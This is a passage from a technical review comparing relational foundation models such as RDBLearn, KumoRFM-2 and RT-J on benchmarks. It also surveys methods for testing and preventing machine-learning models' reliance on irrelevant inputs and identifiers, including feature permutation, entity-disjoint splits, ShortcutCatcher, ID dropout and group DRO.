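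The Relational Transformer paper describes the model as able to predict new targets in a new database without changing its weights. Xu and colleagues point out that this ability may depend little on the encoder. When pretraining leaves out the test database, the model averages 70.1 on RelBench classification, while predicting the average of an entity's past labels gives 66.7. The Griffin paper concentrates on fine-tuning for each database, so a test without fine-tuning doesn't show that model's best performance.

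RDBLearn did less well at predicting quantities. Its error was lower than KumoRFM's on four of seven RelBench regression tasks and higher on the other three, which were predicting item sales, votes on posts and the success of clinical trial sites. On item sales, its error was 60% higher (0.064 compared with 0.040). On average, the two systems performed about equally, and RelGT did better than both.

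RDBLearn beat Griffin and RandGNN on each of five tasks from RelBench-v2, a newer release. It also beat a graph network trained on each task, except at predicting beer ratings, where its error was 0.434 and the trained network's was 0.323. On 4DBInfer, another set of databases, RandGNN matched RDBLearn at predicting which Amazon customers would leave. RDBLearn did badly on Outbrain, a dataset of clicks on recommended links, where its AUC was 54.5 and the networks trained on that task scored between 61 and 63.

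A later version of RDBLearn, which still kept the columns separate, scored 63.8 on Outbrain, nine points higher than the earlier version. That gain is almost twice the average difference between RDBLearn and RandGNN on RelBench, so improvements unrelated to mixing columns can change these scores a lot.

### Separating the encoder from everything else

RandGNN is the best control in the first set of results because it shares RDBLearn's type of decoder. It scored 4.8 points lower than RDBLearn on average. Much of that difference comes from the clinical trial task, where it trailed by 15.6 points. Without that task the average difference is still 3.2 points, so mixing columns at random seems to lower scores.

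But RandGNN's encoder has random weights, so its results cannot show what happens when an encoder learns to mix columns. KumoRFM's trained encoder also mixes columns, and KumoRFM scored 2.7 points higher than RandGNN, but the two models also have different decoders. The simulation with added noise columns in the last section has the same limitation as RandGNN because its encoder also had random weights.

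Xu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of encoder with and without training on the task. With training, RelGT's encoder generally did better than column-wise summaries fed to AutoGluon, a package that trains and combines ordinary tabular models. Without it, column-wise summaries did better, as RDBLearn's lead over KumoRFM shows. We would expect this pattern if a trained encoder needs labels from the database at hand to learn which columns to ignore, but it could have other causes because the decoders also differed.

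A comparison from graph research reduces that problem. GraphPFN has a trained encoder and G2T uses fixed column-wise summaries, but both decoders use the design of LimiX, a tabular model. Xu and colleagues compared published results for the two and found the same reversal. This is their cleanest evidence that training a shared encoder may not help on unfamiliar data. It doesn't show that irrelevant inputs caused the reversal, however, because the graphs contained only one type of record and the comparison did not vary the number of useless columns.

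The choice of labelled examples matters too. RT-J, a newer version of the Relational Transformer, collects examples by following random links from the record it has to predict. RDBLearn uses one random sample from the whole database for every prediction. In their November paper, Xu and colleagues gave RDBLearn the examples that RT-J's method selects. Its mean AUC on twelve RelBench tasks fell from 75.0 to about 72, slightly below RT-J's score of about 73. With a much smaller set of examples, RDBLearn scored about 65 and RT-J about 69.

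RT-J, the system with the trained encoder, did better when both systems had the same examples. The test favours RT-J because its pretraining had prepared it for examples chosen this way, while RDBLearn's decoder had never been given such examples. Still, the result means that RDBLearn's advantage over RT-J in ordinary use may come from its examples rather than its encoder.

### KumoRFM-2 narrows the gap

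The November paper covers six benchmarks and adds KumoRFM-2 and TabPFN-Rel, another system with column-wise summaries. The table shows average results for the open version of TabPFN-Rel and the scores KumoRFM-2's developers reported on RelBench-v1. SALT is a set of business records in which the model must fill in missing fields, and the top score is 1.

| Benchmark | KumoRFM-2 | RDBLearn | TabPFN-Rel | RT-J |
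|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelBench-v1, classification (AUC) | 75.74 | 75.25 | 75.24 | 69.91 |
| RelBench-v1, regression (error, lower is better) | 0.986 | 1.066 | 1.058 | 1.156 |
| RelBench-v2, classification (AUC) | 79.78 | 80.64 | 79.31 | – |
| 4DBInfer (AUC) | 79.96 | 81.62 | 81.51 | – |
| SALT (ranking score) | 0.82 | 0.88 | – | – |

The paper's regression results contradict the caption of its main chart, which says that an approach based on single-table models wins on every benchmark. KumoRFM-2 had a lower average error than RDBLearn and both versions of TabPFN-Rel, even in an independent rerun where its error was higher, at 1.015. On RelBench-v1 classification, KumoRFM-2 scored 74.83 in the rerun, just below RDBLearn. The closed version of TabPFN-Rel scored highest, at 76.70, but it also uses text and includes undisclosed changes for relational data.

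Item sales was again a weak point. RDBLearn and both versions of TabPFN-Rel had errors between 0.060 and 0.063, compared with 0.050 for RT-J and 0.034 for KumoRFM-2 (0.043 in the rerun). Since all three column-wise systems had higher errors, their summaries may discard information needed for this task.

KumoRFM-2 gives labels to its encoder, whereas KumoRFM did not. On the three RelBench-v2 tasks that use a database of beer reviews, KumoRFM trailed RDBLearn by an average of 7.3 points, and KumoRFM-2 trailed it by 1.2. This suggests that the lack of labels limited the older encoder. Hudovernik and colleagues also changed other parts of the system, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

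The KumoRFM-2 paper presents the model as a way to make predictions without training a new model, on databases of more than 500 billion rows. The benchmark results support the claim that one set of weights can work well across many databases, but they don't show that those weights need to be in the encoder, since RDBLearn does about as well without encoder weights. In July, Xu and Wipf had similarly found no unequivocal advantage for trained encoders, even those that receive labels.

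Fine-tuning makes a larger difference. Training RT-J separately on each task raised its mean AUC on RelBench-v1 from 69.91 to 76.03 and lowered its regression error from 1.156 to 0.937, below RelGT's 1.030. Weights that perform poorly when used unchanged on every database can therefore still be a good starting point for fine-tuning.

### When the links are useless

In the November paper, Xu and colleagues also made databases in which most of the relational information should be irrelevant. They started with single tables and used a column, such as product type, to create a second table that listed the types. They linked each product to its type, which put any two products of the same type two links apart. They kept the original labels, so a good model would mostly have to ignore information from the linked products.

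They did this for 19 tables, with up to five columns each. KumoRFM-2 ran out of memory on four of the tables. The averages for the other 15 include TabPFN-v3, a tabular model that received the original table without the links. TabPFN-v3 also served as RDBLearn's decoder. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in a quantity that a model explains.

| Task | TabPFN-v3, no links | RDBLearn | KumoRFM-2 | RT-J |
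|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (AUC) | 0.862 | 0.830 | 0.790 | 0.575 |
| Regression ($R^2$) | 0.531 | 0.552 | 0.452 | 0.229 |

KumoRFM-2 did much better than RT-J but trailed RDBLearn on both kinds of task. The gap with RDBLearn may mean that a trained encoder has more trouble ignoring useless links, but Xu and colleagues did not run KumoRFM-2 on the original tables, so some or all of the gap could come from a weaker tabular component. RT-J is at a particular disadvantage because its random walks can get stuck among records of the same type and never reach more informative examples.

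RDBLearn also scored below TabPFN-v3 on all nine classification tasks, with an AUC of 0.727 compared with 0.806 on hotel bookings. Useless columns evidently can still hurt performance when selection is left to a decoder with labels. Another possible cause is that the conversion turned ordinary columns into keys, which a relational system may use as links rather than as inputs. For regression, RDBLearn's slightly higher average suggests that some of the links carried real information.

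Xu and colleagues then gradually replaced the regression labels with artificial ones that depended on the linked rows. RDBLearn's $R^2$ rose from 0.368 to 0.507, while KumoRFM-2's stayed between 0.19 and 0.27. They computed the artificial labels from each column's skewness among the linked rows. Skewness is a column-wise summary, so the test suited RDBLearn's design.

### Noise columns in a trained encoder

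One experiment in the November paper comes closer to the central question because it tests systems with trained encoders on databases with added useless columns. The models learned from 3,200 of the 4,000 labelled records in each artificial database. Each record was linked to between 2 and 20 rows in another table. Two columns of that table determined the label, and Xu and colleagues added random columns of the same kind until the table had between 8 and 96 columns in total. They used four rules for the label, including one based on the average product of the two columns and another based on whether the number of rows with a 1 in both was odd.

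RDBLearn was competitive with KumoRFM-2 throughout, and its performance changed less as the table grew wider. The change in KumoRFM-2's performance differs somewhat from the nearly constant accuracy that Hudovernik and colleagues reported for it. RT-J did poorly, but here too its random walks could not get from one labelled record to another.

The label rules may explain the difference. Each rule depends on a pair of columns, and the number of possible pairs rises from 28 in the narrowest table to 4,560 in the widest. The extra pairs make the task harder for any system that has to find the right one, even if it is good at ignoring individual noise columns. RDBLearn relies on separate summaries, and one of the four rules is the product of two column means, which its decoder can calculate directly. A drop in KumoRFM-2's accuracy on this test therefore needn't mean that shared weights prevented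 it from ignoring noise.

The added columns were also fresh random values, and neither group added an identifier that recurs across rows.

A related test shows that trained encoders can lose useful inputs as well as keep useless ones. For each of nine pairs of columns in the clinical trial database, Xu and colleagues created labels from the average product of the two columns. They then added the product as its own column, as a knowledgeable analyst might. RDBLearn improved consistently, while KumoRFM-2 and RT-J improved less and sometimes not at all.

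The task was easy for RDBLearn because the label was the mean of the new column and RDBLearn computes the mean of every column, so the table it passed to its decoder already contained the right answer. It is more surprising that KumoRFM-2 sometimes failed to benefit from the new column, since its encoder receives labels that it could have used to identify that column as relevant.

### What universal encoders gain and lose

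Peleška and Šír make a more limited claim for trained shared encoders, arguing that an encoder which reads column names and statistics can adapt quickly to a new database and save memory. They pretrained a model on several databases, froze the encoder, and trained the remaining parts for 5,000 steps on a database left out of pretraining. On some tasks, such as predicting votes on posts, this matched or beat a network trained from scratch with a separate encoder for each table. Training only the prediction head worked less well.

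They also measured the drop in performance on regression tasks. The table shows the number of data columns in each database and the error on test data for the tasks where rounding doesn't hide the difference.

| Task | Data columns | Separate encoders | Shared encoder | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, value of a customer | 10 | 15.55 | 16.79 | 8% |
| Amazon, value of an item | 10 | 56.35 | 61.53 | 9% |
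| Formula 1, finishing position | 45 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 12% |
| Clinical trials, adverse events | 110 | 47.04 | 55.79 | 19% |
| Clinical trials, success of sites | 110 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 21% |

The shared model trailed the competing model by more in databases with more columns. This would fit a shared encoder having trouble ignoring irrelevant columns, but three databases are too few to establish a trend. Model size may also explain part of the gap, because the competing model grew from 52 MB for Amazon to 369 MB for clinical trials, while the shared model never exceeded 34 MB. The shared model also used the same weights for every type of link, as well as for every table, so the row encoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.

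In another experiment, Peleška and Šír trained the encoder along with the rest of the model, so that it could learn from the new database's labels which columns to ignore. This made little difference, which suggests that frozen weights are not the main problem. Either the pretrained encoder already passed on the information the later layers needed, or 5,000 training steps were too few to improve it. They did not add noise columns, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

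### Which columns do trained models use?

A network can be accurate and still depend on useless columns, so it helps to measure how each column affects its predictions. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) studied a graph network and RelGT on eight RelBench tasks, with databases of 21 to 140 columns. In the simplest of their four methods, they replaced all the values in a column with its mean or most common value and measured how much the predictions changed.

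Most of the methods gave high scores to only a few columns and very low scores to the vast majority. The top columns often made sense. To predict a racing driver's finishing position, RelGT relied most on positions in earlier races, and to predict how many events a user would attend, it relied most on the user's past replies to invitations. The methods agreed less on classification tasks than on regression tasks.

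These networks had trained with labels on the same database they were tested on. The results are consistent with an encoder learning to disregard most columns under those conditions. They are weaker evidence that it ignores those columns completely, because each score is relative to the most important column and many small effects could add up. Replacing one column at a time can also miss columns that substitute for each other, as the header fields did in encrypted traffic. Two of the other methods allow for this by changing many combinations of columns.

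Levi-Yosefi and colleagues left out the keys that link tables, because changing a key changes the structure of the database. Their study therefore does not measure reliance on identifiers such as customer numbers when these serve as keys. They leave relational foundation models to future work.

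## How can one tell whether a model relies on an irrelevant input?

Replacing a column with its average, as Levi-Yosefi and colleagues did, tests whether a trained network uses that column. It doesn't test whether the column contains information about the label or whether a network needs the column to predict well, though these three questions are easy to confuse.

An input is informative if it helps to predict the label on its own. A trained model uses the input if changing it changes the model's predictions. A model needs the input if retraining without it gives worse predictions. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that an input can meet some of these conditions but not others. If the label is the XOR of two coin tosses, neither toss predicts anything alone, but an accurate model needs both. If one column determines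 the label and another is a noisy copy of it, the copy is informative, but the model does not need it.

A model can even use inputs that are neither informative nor necessary. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and have nothing to do with the label $y$, and a model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. Its prediction is always zero, which is as good as any. If all three variables have mean zero and variance 1, its squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ between records breaks the match with $x_2$, and the error becomes

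$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \tilde{x}_1 + x_2)^2\big] = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3,$$

where $\tilde{x}_1$ is the shuffled value. Something similar happened in a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, where a linear model gave two nearly identical useless columns weights of 0.36 and −0.36. Such a model works until the two columns stop agreeing.

### Training on the suspect field alone

A researcher can test whether a suspect field contains information about the label by training a model on that field alone and checking whether it beats guessing. BiasSeeker measures much the same thing with adjusted mutual information, which doesn't require training a model.

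A high score suggests that a model given the full input may use the field, but doesn't prove that it does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on a language task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The language model RoBERTa chose correctly 70% of the time when given only the second sentence and 91% when given both, compared with about a third for guessing.

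They then took 300 examples that simple models could get right, mostly without the first sentence, and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answer. The full model gave the new answer in 73% of cases on average, so it mostly used the first sentence. But its accuracy was only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "implies", so some reliance on the second sentence may remain. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that such reliance depends on the task and the data.

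A low score does not clear a field either, because the field may matter only in combination with another, as in the XOR example.

### Removing the field and retraining

Retraining without a field shows whether a model needs it. Yu and colleagues compared this test with training on one field alone, using a linear classifier that read packet headers as text. For each field alone, they measured how much macro-F1 fell when they stopped dividing packets at random and kept each flow on one side of the split. They also removed each field from the full set and retrained. The losses on ISCX-VPN, in points, were:

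| Header field | Field alone, when flows are kept apart | Field removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Destination port | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| Source port | 43.1 | 0.0 |
| Window size | 29.3 | 0.1 |
| Acknowledgement number | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Sequence number | 21.6 | 0.2 |
| Source address | 13.7 | 1.2 |

A classifier given only the destination port must have scored at least 48 with a random split, yet the full classifier scored almost as well without the port as with it. Other fields could evidently supply the same information.

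Importance rankings can mislead in the same way. On CSTNET-TLS1.3, Yu and colleagues ranked the fields with four importance measures, three times each. The source address was in the top five in 11 of the 12 rankings, and the destination address in eight. Removing the source address lowered the score by 22.4 points, but removing the destination address raised it by 0.4.

One remedy is to remove fields in groups. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes a growing share of the inputs, starting with those ranked most important, and trains a new network each time. The paper warns that accuracy may not fall until every input with the same information is gone. A complementary procedure keeps only the top-ranked inputs and checks whether a network can still learn. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points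 out that both procedures take a lot of computation, since every measurement requires a full training run.

Retraining without a field also produces a different model. Even if the new model does just as well, the original may still depend on that field. For example, Cherepanov and colleagues' traffic network failed when they masked ports and sequence numbers, although it could have learned to do without them.

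### Changing the field at test time

A researcher who wants to learn about the original model has to change its input without changing its weights. The usual method is to shuffle one column between test records and measure how much the error rises. This keeps the column's values realistic but can create records that could never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that receives both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status means testing the model on pregnant men, who do not appear in the training data.

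In simulations with ten inputs and a known linear rule, five inputs had equal influence on the label, and two of these five were strongly correlated with each other. Shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to depend more on the correlated pair than on the other three. The pair often ranked above an input with 20% more influence. Linear models gave the right ranking, because they follow the same straight line outside the range of their data.

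Replacing values with zeros causes a similar problem. Yu and colleagues measured it by zeroing the IP addresses either in the test data only or in both the training and test data. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Model and dataset | Original addresses | Zeros in test only | Zeros in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |
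| ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |

YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 to 13 points when zeros replaced the addresses only in the test data, and recovered nearly all of that loss when they were trained on zeros too. Yu and colleagues conclude that the drop mostly reflected the mismatch between training and test inputs. It does not measure how much information only the addresses could provide. The original models may still have used the addresses to some extent, since retraining could have taught the models to use other inputs instead. Giving each flow new addresses instead of zeros had a similar effect, with a drop of 10 to 11 points and almost full recovery.

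ET-BERT recovered 31 points but remained 47.1 points below its original score. It may have depended on the addresses in this dataset, or its pretrained weights may have adapted poorly to packets full of zeros. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Blacking out part of an image causes the same difficulty, because the blacked-out patch is itself unusual. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), removing random parts of the image changed a convolutional network's predictions sooner than a vision transformer's. A useful control is to alter random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their X-rays.

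In tabular data, a researcher can use conditional permutation, which shuffles a column's values only between records that are similar in their other columns. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that this can be necessary because ordinary shuffling can give a useless column a nonzero importance score, however large the test set, if the column is correlated with others. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for when ordinary shuffling has inflated a score in this way.

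However, conditional permutation can fail to detect that a model relies on an identifier. If a customer's postcode and date of birth almost determine the customer number, the records most similar to a given one belong to the same customer. Shuffling the number among those records changes nothing, even if the model relies on it heavily.

### Keeping machines and people apart

An entity-disjoint split tests whether a model can do without familiar people, devices or sessions. Its result depends on which of these the researcher keeps apart. Yu and colleagues first divided whole flows at random, then also kept all flows opened by the same machine, the initiator, on one side. The macro-F1 scores were:

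| Model | ISCX-VPN, random flows | ISCX-VPN, initiators apart | USTC-TFC, random flows | USTC-TFC, initiators apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 | 98.7 | 75.4 |
| Linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 | 97.8 | 74.1 |

Both versions keep each flow's packets on one side of the split, so leakage within flows cannot explain these drops. The networks' large lead over the linear classifier on ISCX-VPN nearly disappeared on unfamiliar machines.

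These drops do not prove that the models used an identifier, because machines may also run different software or use the same application differently, and a training set with few machines gives a model little chance to learn this variety. The source-address experiment mentioned earlier helps isolate the role of identifiers. Going from no overlap to complete overlap added 32 to 33 points of accuracy, but only about 8 after Yu and colleagues masked the identifiers and retrained. Most of the benefit of familiar machines therefore depended on explicit identifiers. The remaining 8 points could come from hidden identifiers or from real similarities in a machine's traffic.

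They also varied the number of packets taken from each flow. With one packet per flow, splitting packets at random between the training and test sets gave almost the same score as keeping each flow within one set, since no flow could appear in both. With all packets, the random split scored 17.8 points higher on ISCX-VPN and 4.3 points higher on USTC-TFC.

The train-test split also affects what a removal test can detect. On CSTNET-TLS1.3, the linear classifier's macro-F1 fell to 37.6 when source addresses differed between training and testing, and masking identifiers then made little further difference. Masking had little effect because the identifiers had stopped helping, so the result doesn't show that the classifier had ignored them.

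### Transformations that should leave the answer unchanged

Changing an input is most informative when the researcher knows what the right answer should be after the change. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this idea to robots that follow instructions. In training, each task appears with a particular irrelevant visual cue. The test pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for another and counts how often the robot attempts the cue's task. A robot might also fail because the scene is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity alone gives no particular reason to expect it to attempt that task.

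For text, the training data may already contain suitable test examples. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for training texts that contain a suspected cue but whose label differs from the one the cue suggests. If the model predicts the cue's label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue, *UNMASK* then tests the cue on edited versions of the text.

Tanaka and colleagues found a case where the correct answer provably stays the same. The task is to predict which of two optimisation algorithms, BIPOP CMA-ES or Adaptive Nelder–Mead, will find a lower point on a function within a fixed number of tries. The model receives 59 summary features, which software computes from 500 sampled points and the function's values there. Both algorithms are comparison-based, meaning that they use only the order of the values, so changing the values without changing their order does not affect the answer.

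The researchers' Rubber Ruler Test stretches and compresses the values without changing their order. It applies a strictly increasing function $g$, so that

$$f(a) < f(b) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g(f(a)) < g(f(b)).$$

If both runs start from the same random seed, the algorithm tries the same first points. Every comparison comes out as before, so it chooses the same points at every later step and the winner cannot change. The researchers reran the algorithms 14,880 times on each of ten transformed test sets and found no difference in where the search ended.

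The features can change, though. Suppose three points have values 1, 4 and 9. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they become 0, 0.375 and 1. After taking square roots, the values are 1, 2 and 3, which rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1. Normalising the data therefore doesn't remove the effect. The test draws a new transformation for each problem from

$$\psi(t) = \frac{\int_0^t e^{s(u)}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{s(u)}\,du},$$

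where $s$ is a random smooth curve. Since $e^{s(u)}$ is always positive, $\psi$ always rises.

Tanaka and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,400 problems from 24 standard functions and tested it on 240 others from the same functions. With all 59 features, its $R^2$ was 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on transformed versions of them. Four more random draws gave values between −0.04 and 0.13. (A negative $R^2$ is worse than always predicting the average.) A network that received only the 36 features the transformation cannot change scored 0.45 on both sets. The first network had those 36 features too, but it also relied on the other 23. Two tree-based models fell from 0.83 to 0.17, so this shortcut doesn't require a neural network.

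The transformed features may be unfamiliar to the model, as zeroed addresses were to YaTC, but the transformation here removes nothing that affects the outcome. Any change in the prediction must come from information that the algorithms ignore, although the size of the drop depends on how strongly the test distorts the values.

The researchers then tried two remedies. One replaces the values with their ranks before computing the features. The other is data augmentation, which here means adding a transformed copy of every training problem. They tested the augmented models on four kinds of transformation absent from training. The $R^2$ values were:

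| Features | Original problems | Transformed problems | Original, with augmentation | Transformed, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From values | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| From ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Using ranks removed the drop completely but lowered the score on the original problems. Supplying both ranks and values did not help without augmentation, because the network still relied on the values. Doubling the number of ordinary training problems did not help the value-based features either ($R^2$ = 0.23), so the benefit of augmentation came from the transformed copies rather than the larger training set. With ranks, however, the extra ordinary problems raised $R^2$ to 0.74 on both kinds of test problem.

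The test works only if the transformation does not change the correct answer. SHADE and L-SHADE use the order of function values to choose points, but use the values themselves to adjust their settings. For these two, the transformation changed the outcome a little, and the rank-based score barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61. BOBYQA and Dual Annealing search using the values themselves. The transformation changed which of those two won, so a drop in score was no longer evidence of a shortcut. All three sets of features scored below −0.7 on the transformed problems. Augmentation raised these scores only slightly above zero and lowered the rank-based score on the original problems from 0.63 to 0.33.

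A model that passes the test can still rely on other shortcuts. The training and test problems came from the same 24 functions, so a model could do well by recognising the function. When Tanaka and colleagues left one function out of training at a time, $R^2$ was negative in every condition, including those with ranks. It is also uncertain whether the difference between 0.23 and 0.45 would hold for other functions, though the drop from 0.85 remained clear when they allowed for a different choice of functions.

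### Comparing two datasets automatically

Often nobody knows in advance which transformation to try. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, use a second dataset instead. Some of them had also worked on the earlier retest of ET-BERT. Their tool needs a large training set and a small, labelled verification set with the same fields but from a different time or network. It works in a loop:

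1. Train a model and rank the fields by how much it relies on them in the training data.
2. Remove each of the top five in turn, retrain, and score the new model on the verification set.
3. Permanently remove the field whose removal gives the best score, then start again.

ShortcutCatcher keeps the best version it finds, and the researchers score that version on a third dataset. Unlike ordinary feature selection, which removes fields that a model hardly uses, ShortcutCatcher looks for fields that the model uses heavily but would do better without in the new setting.

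To imitate a new network, the researchers took later traffic, replaced the IP addresses and shifted the timestamps. A random forest had these macro-F1 scores:

| Task | Test data like the training data | New setting, before the loop | New setting, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kinds of VPN traffic | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| 27 phone apps, a month later | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| 25 phone apps, other versions | 70.5 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
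| 120 websites | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

The loop roughly doubled or tripled most of these scores, but they stayed far below the scores on familiar data. Results with neural networks were similar, except that the loop did not improve a small network's score on the VPN task.

This is partly circular, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They changed the addresses and timestamps themselves, so it isn't surprising that the tool flagged them. The new finding was that it also flagged TCP checksums in the phone-app data. A checksum should depend on a packet's contents, but the phones had left its calculation to their network hardware, so the recordings contained the same incorrect value for every packet in a flow. This value worked as a hidden identifier, and the tool detected it only because the researchers had recalculated the checksums after editing the addresses.

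The result for each field depends on the verification set, so the tool cannot detect a flaw that this set shares with the training set. For example, when the later traffic kept its original addresses, the tool found no improvement on the 120 websites, and the score stayed at 69.2. The tool also removes only one field at a time, so it can miss a pair of fields if the model can use either in place of the other.

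### A table with a suspicious customer number

Suppose a shop has 50,000 orders from 10,000 customers and wants to predict which orders will come back. One column is the customer number. The shop will use the model on new customers. (If it only wanted predictions for existing customers, remembering who often returns things would be legitimate.)

Start by training the same model four times on equally many orders, with and without the number, and with each of two splits. The AUCs might look like this:

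| | Orders divided at random | Customers kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| With the number | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Without the number | 0.76 | 0.74 |

In this case the number helps the model recognise familiar customers and makes it worse on new ones. Other results would mean other things:

- If the model scored 0.86 on the random split even without the number, other columns, such as postcode and date of birth, might be identifying the customer.
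- If the number improved the score on new customers, it would contain something more than identity. Shops often issue numbers in order, so it might show when a customer joined.
- If all four scores were about equal, the model would not need the number, but it might still use it.

Next, the shop should train a model on the customer number alone, with no customer in both the training and test data. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the model learned nothing from the number that applies to new customers. A clearly higher AUC would suggest that ranges of numbers help predict the outcome, as ranges of patient numbers did in the 2008 breast cancer contest. The shop should then test on later orders, because new customers will have higher numbers than any in the training data.

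One can test whether the original model uses the number by keeping its weights fixed and swapping numbers between test customers who joined in the same month, which avoids impossible combinations of number and joining date. If the predictions change, the model uses the number. If they don't, it may still use the range the number falls in, because the swap hardly changes that. To check this, one can give each customer a new random number, use it in all of that customer's orders, and retrain with the random split. If the score stays at 0.86, the model was probably recognising individual customers. If it falls towards 0.76, the model was probably using the order of the numbers.

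Deleting the column may not be enough, because other columns may substitute for it. One can check by deleting it and repeating the shuffle test that Chaibub Neto and colleagues used on voice recordings, with customers in place of speakers. An AUC well above 0.5 would mean that the remaining columns still identify customers.

In a relational database, the customer number may be the key that links orders to customers. Deleting it would also disconnect customers from their purchase histories, so a worse score would not show that the model had used the number itself. Renumbering the customers consistently across all tables avoids this problem because it preserves the links. If the predictions then change by more than they do between identical runs, the model is using the number as a value.

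## What makes a model ignore an input it should not use?

Deleting a harmful input before training guarantees that the network can't use it, but not that the network will use a core feature instead. ET-BERT still scored 52% after researchers deleted sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps, probably in part because other fields also leaked the answer. A developer therefore has to delete an input together with its substitutes, then test again. Masking, which replaces every value with the same constant, has the same effect as deletion if the developer does it both in training and in use.

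Both methods also discard anything useful in the field. The difference between two sequence numbers, for example, shows how many bytes a machine sent between two packets. Relative values keep this information. If a flow starts at the random number $r$ and the machine has sent $b_i$ bytes before packet $i$, the sequence numbers are $s_i = r + b_i$, and

$$s_i - s_1 = b_i - b_1.$$

Subtracting the first packet's value from the current one cancels the random start. In the same way, the time since a flow began doesn't reveal the day it was recorded. The model needs the first packet of the flow as well as the current one, so a classifier that receives single packets can't use this remedy. Replacing values with ranks is similar, but it lowered the score on ordinary problems in the tests on optimisation algorithms.

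A developer can also randomise a field during training, for instance by adding the same random offset to every sequence number in a flow. The differences between the numbers stay the same, but their absolute values no longer predict anything. The developer needs to draw a new offset on every pass through the data, because an offset drawn only once, while preparing the dataset, gives each flow a new hidden identifier.

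### Hiding an identifier some of the time

ID dropout is a compromise between keeping an identifier and deleting it. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system that recommends AI models for a given dataset. The system learns from 1.62 million published test results, and each model and dataset has an ID with its own row in an embedding table. A newly released model has no trained row, so the system also needs to learn from names, descriptions and model sizes.

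During training, ModelLens replaces each ID's row with a shared "unknown" vector 10% of the time, choosing separately for the model and the dataset. A new model or dataset gets the unknown vector, which ModelLens has already been trained to handle.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a network predicts the label $y_i$ from a core feature $c_i$ and a number $r_i$ stored for the ID. With probability $p$, it uses the shared number $u$ instead of $r_i$. The expected loss is

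$$(1-p)\sum_i (y_i - wc_i - r_i)^2 + p\sum_i (y_i - wc_i - u)^2.$$

If every ID occurs only once, the stored numbers can make the first sum zero for any $w$. The second sum, which is the loss of a model that never had the ID, then determines $w$. A low dropout rate therefore leads to the same $w$ as a high one, but training may take longer. Without dropout ($p = 0$), improving $w$ would not lower the loss once the network had memorised the labels.

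The rate at which identifiers are hidden during training matters more when there are several. If the model and dataset identifiers are each hidden independently in 10% of training examples, only 1% of examples lack both, although both are missing when someone wants to try a new model on a new dataset.

Cai and colleagues measured how well the predicted rankings matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. ModelLens scored 0.745 on 609 new datasets and 0.402 on 375 new models. The best competing method that also avoids running the models scored 0.253 on the datasets and 0.307 on the models. The ablations remove parts of the loss or whole features but never switch off ID dropout alone, so how much it contributed to these results is unknown.

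ModelLens also has an embedding for each model family, such as Llama or Qwen, and ID dropout doesn't apply to it. Cai and colleagues left 13 families out of training, so the embeddings for those families stayed untrained. The ranking score on them was −0.075, compared with 0.157 for a system trained on all of them. The untrained embeddings may have caused the drop, but so may the missing data on modern models. The quality of the top ten recommendations fell much less.

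ID dropout doesn't make a network ignore an identifier that is present in the input. ModelLens still uses what it has memorised about models from its training data. This helps if the same entities will appear again, but not if the memorised link is wrong.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Other methods change the training objective rather than the inputs. They divide the data into groups by label and spurious feature. The photographs of cows and camels fall into four groups, and cows on sand are one of the two minority groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a minority group with 2.5% of the photographs has little influence.

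Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

In the usual version, every group contributes to each training step, and groups whose loss has been high get more weight. If the 5% of animals on unexpected backgrounds each end up with 19 times the weight of the others, the two sets count equally, and the background no longer correlates with the label in the weighted data.

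These weights only matter while there is loss left to reduce. A large network can memorise the few cows on sand, and then the training loss is near zero in every group even though the network still relies on grass for new pictures. Group DRO therefore assumes that a network that does well on a group's training examples will also do well on new examples from that group. To make this more likely, developers use strong weight decay and stop training early. They also need to know the group of every training and validation example.

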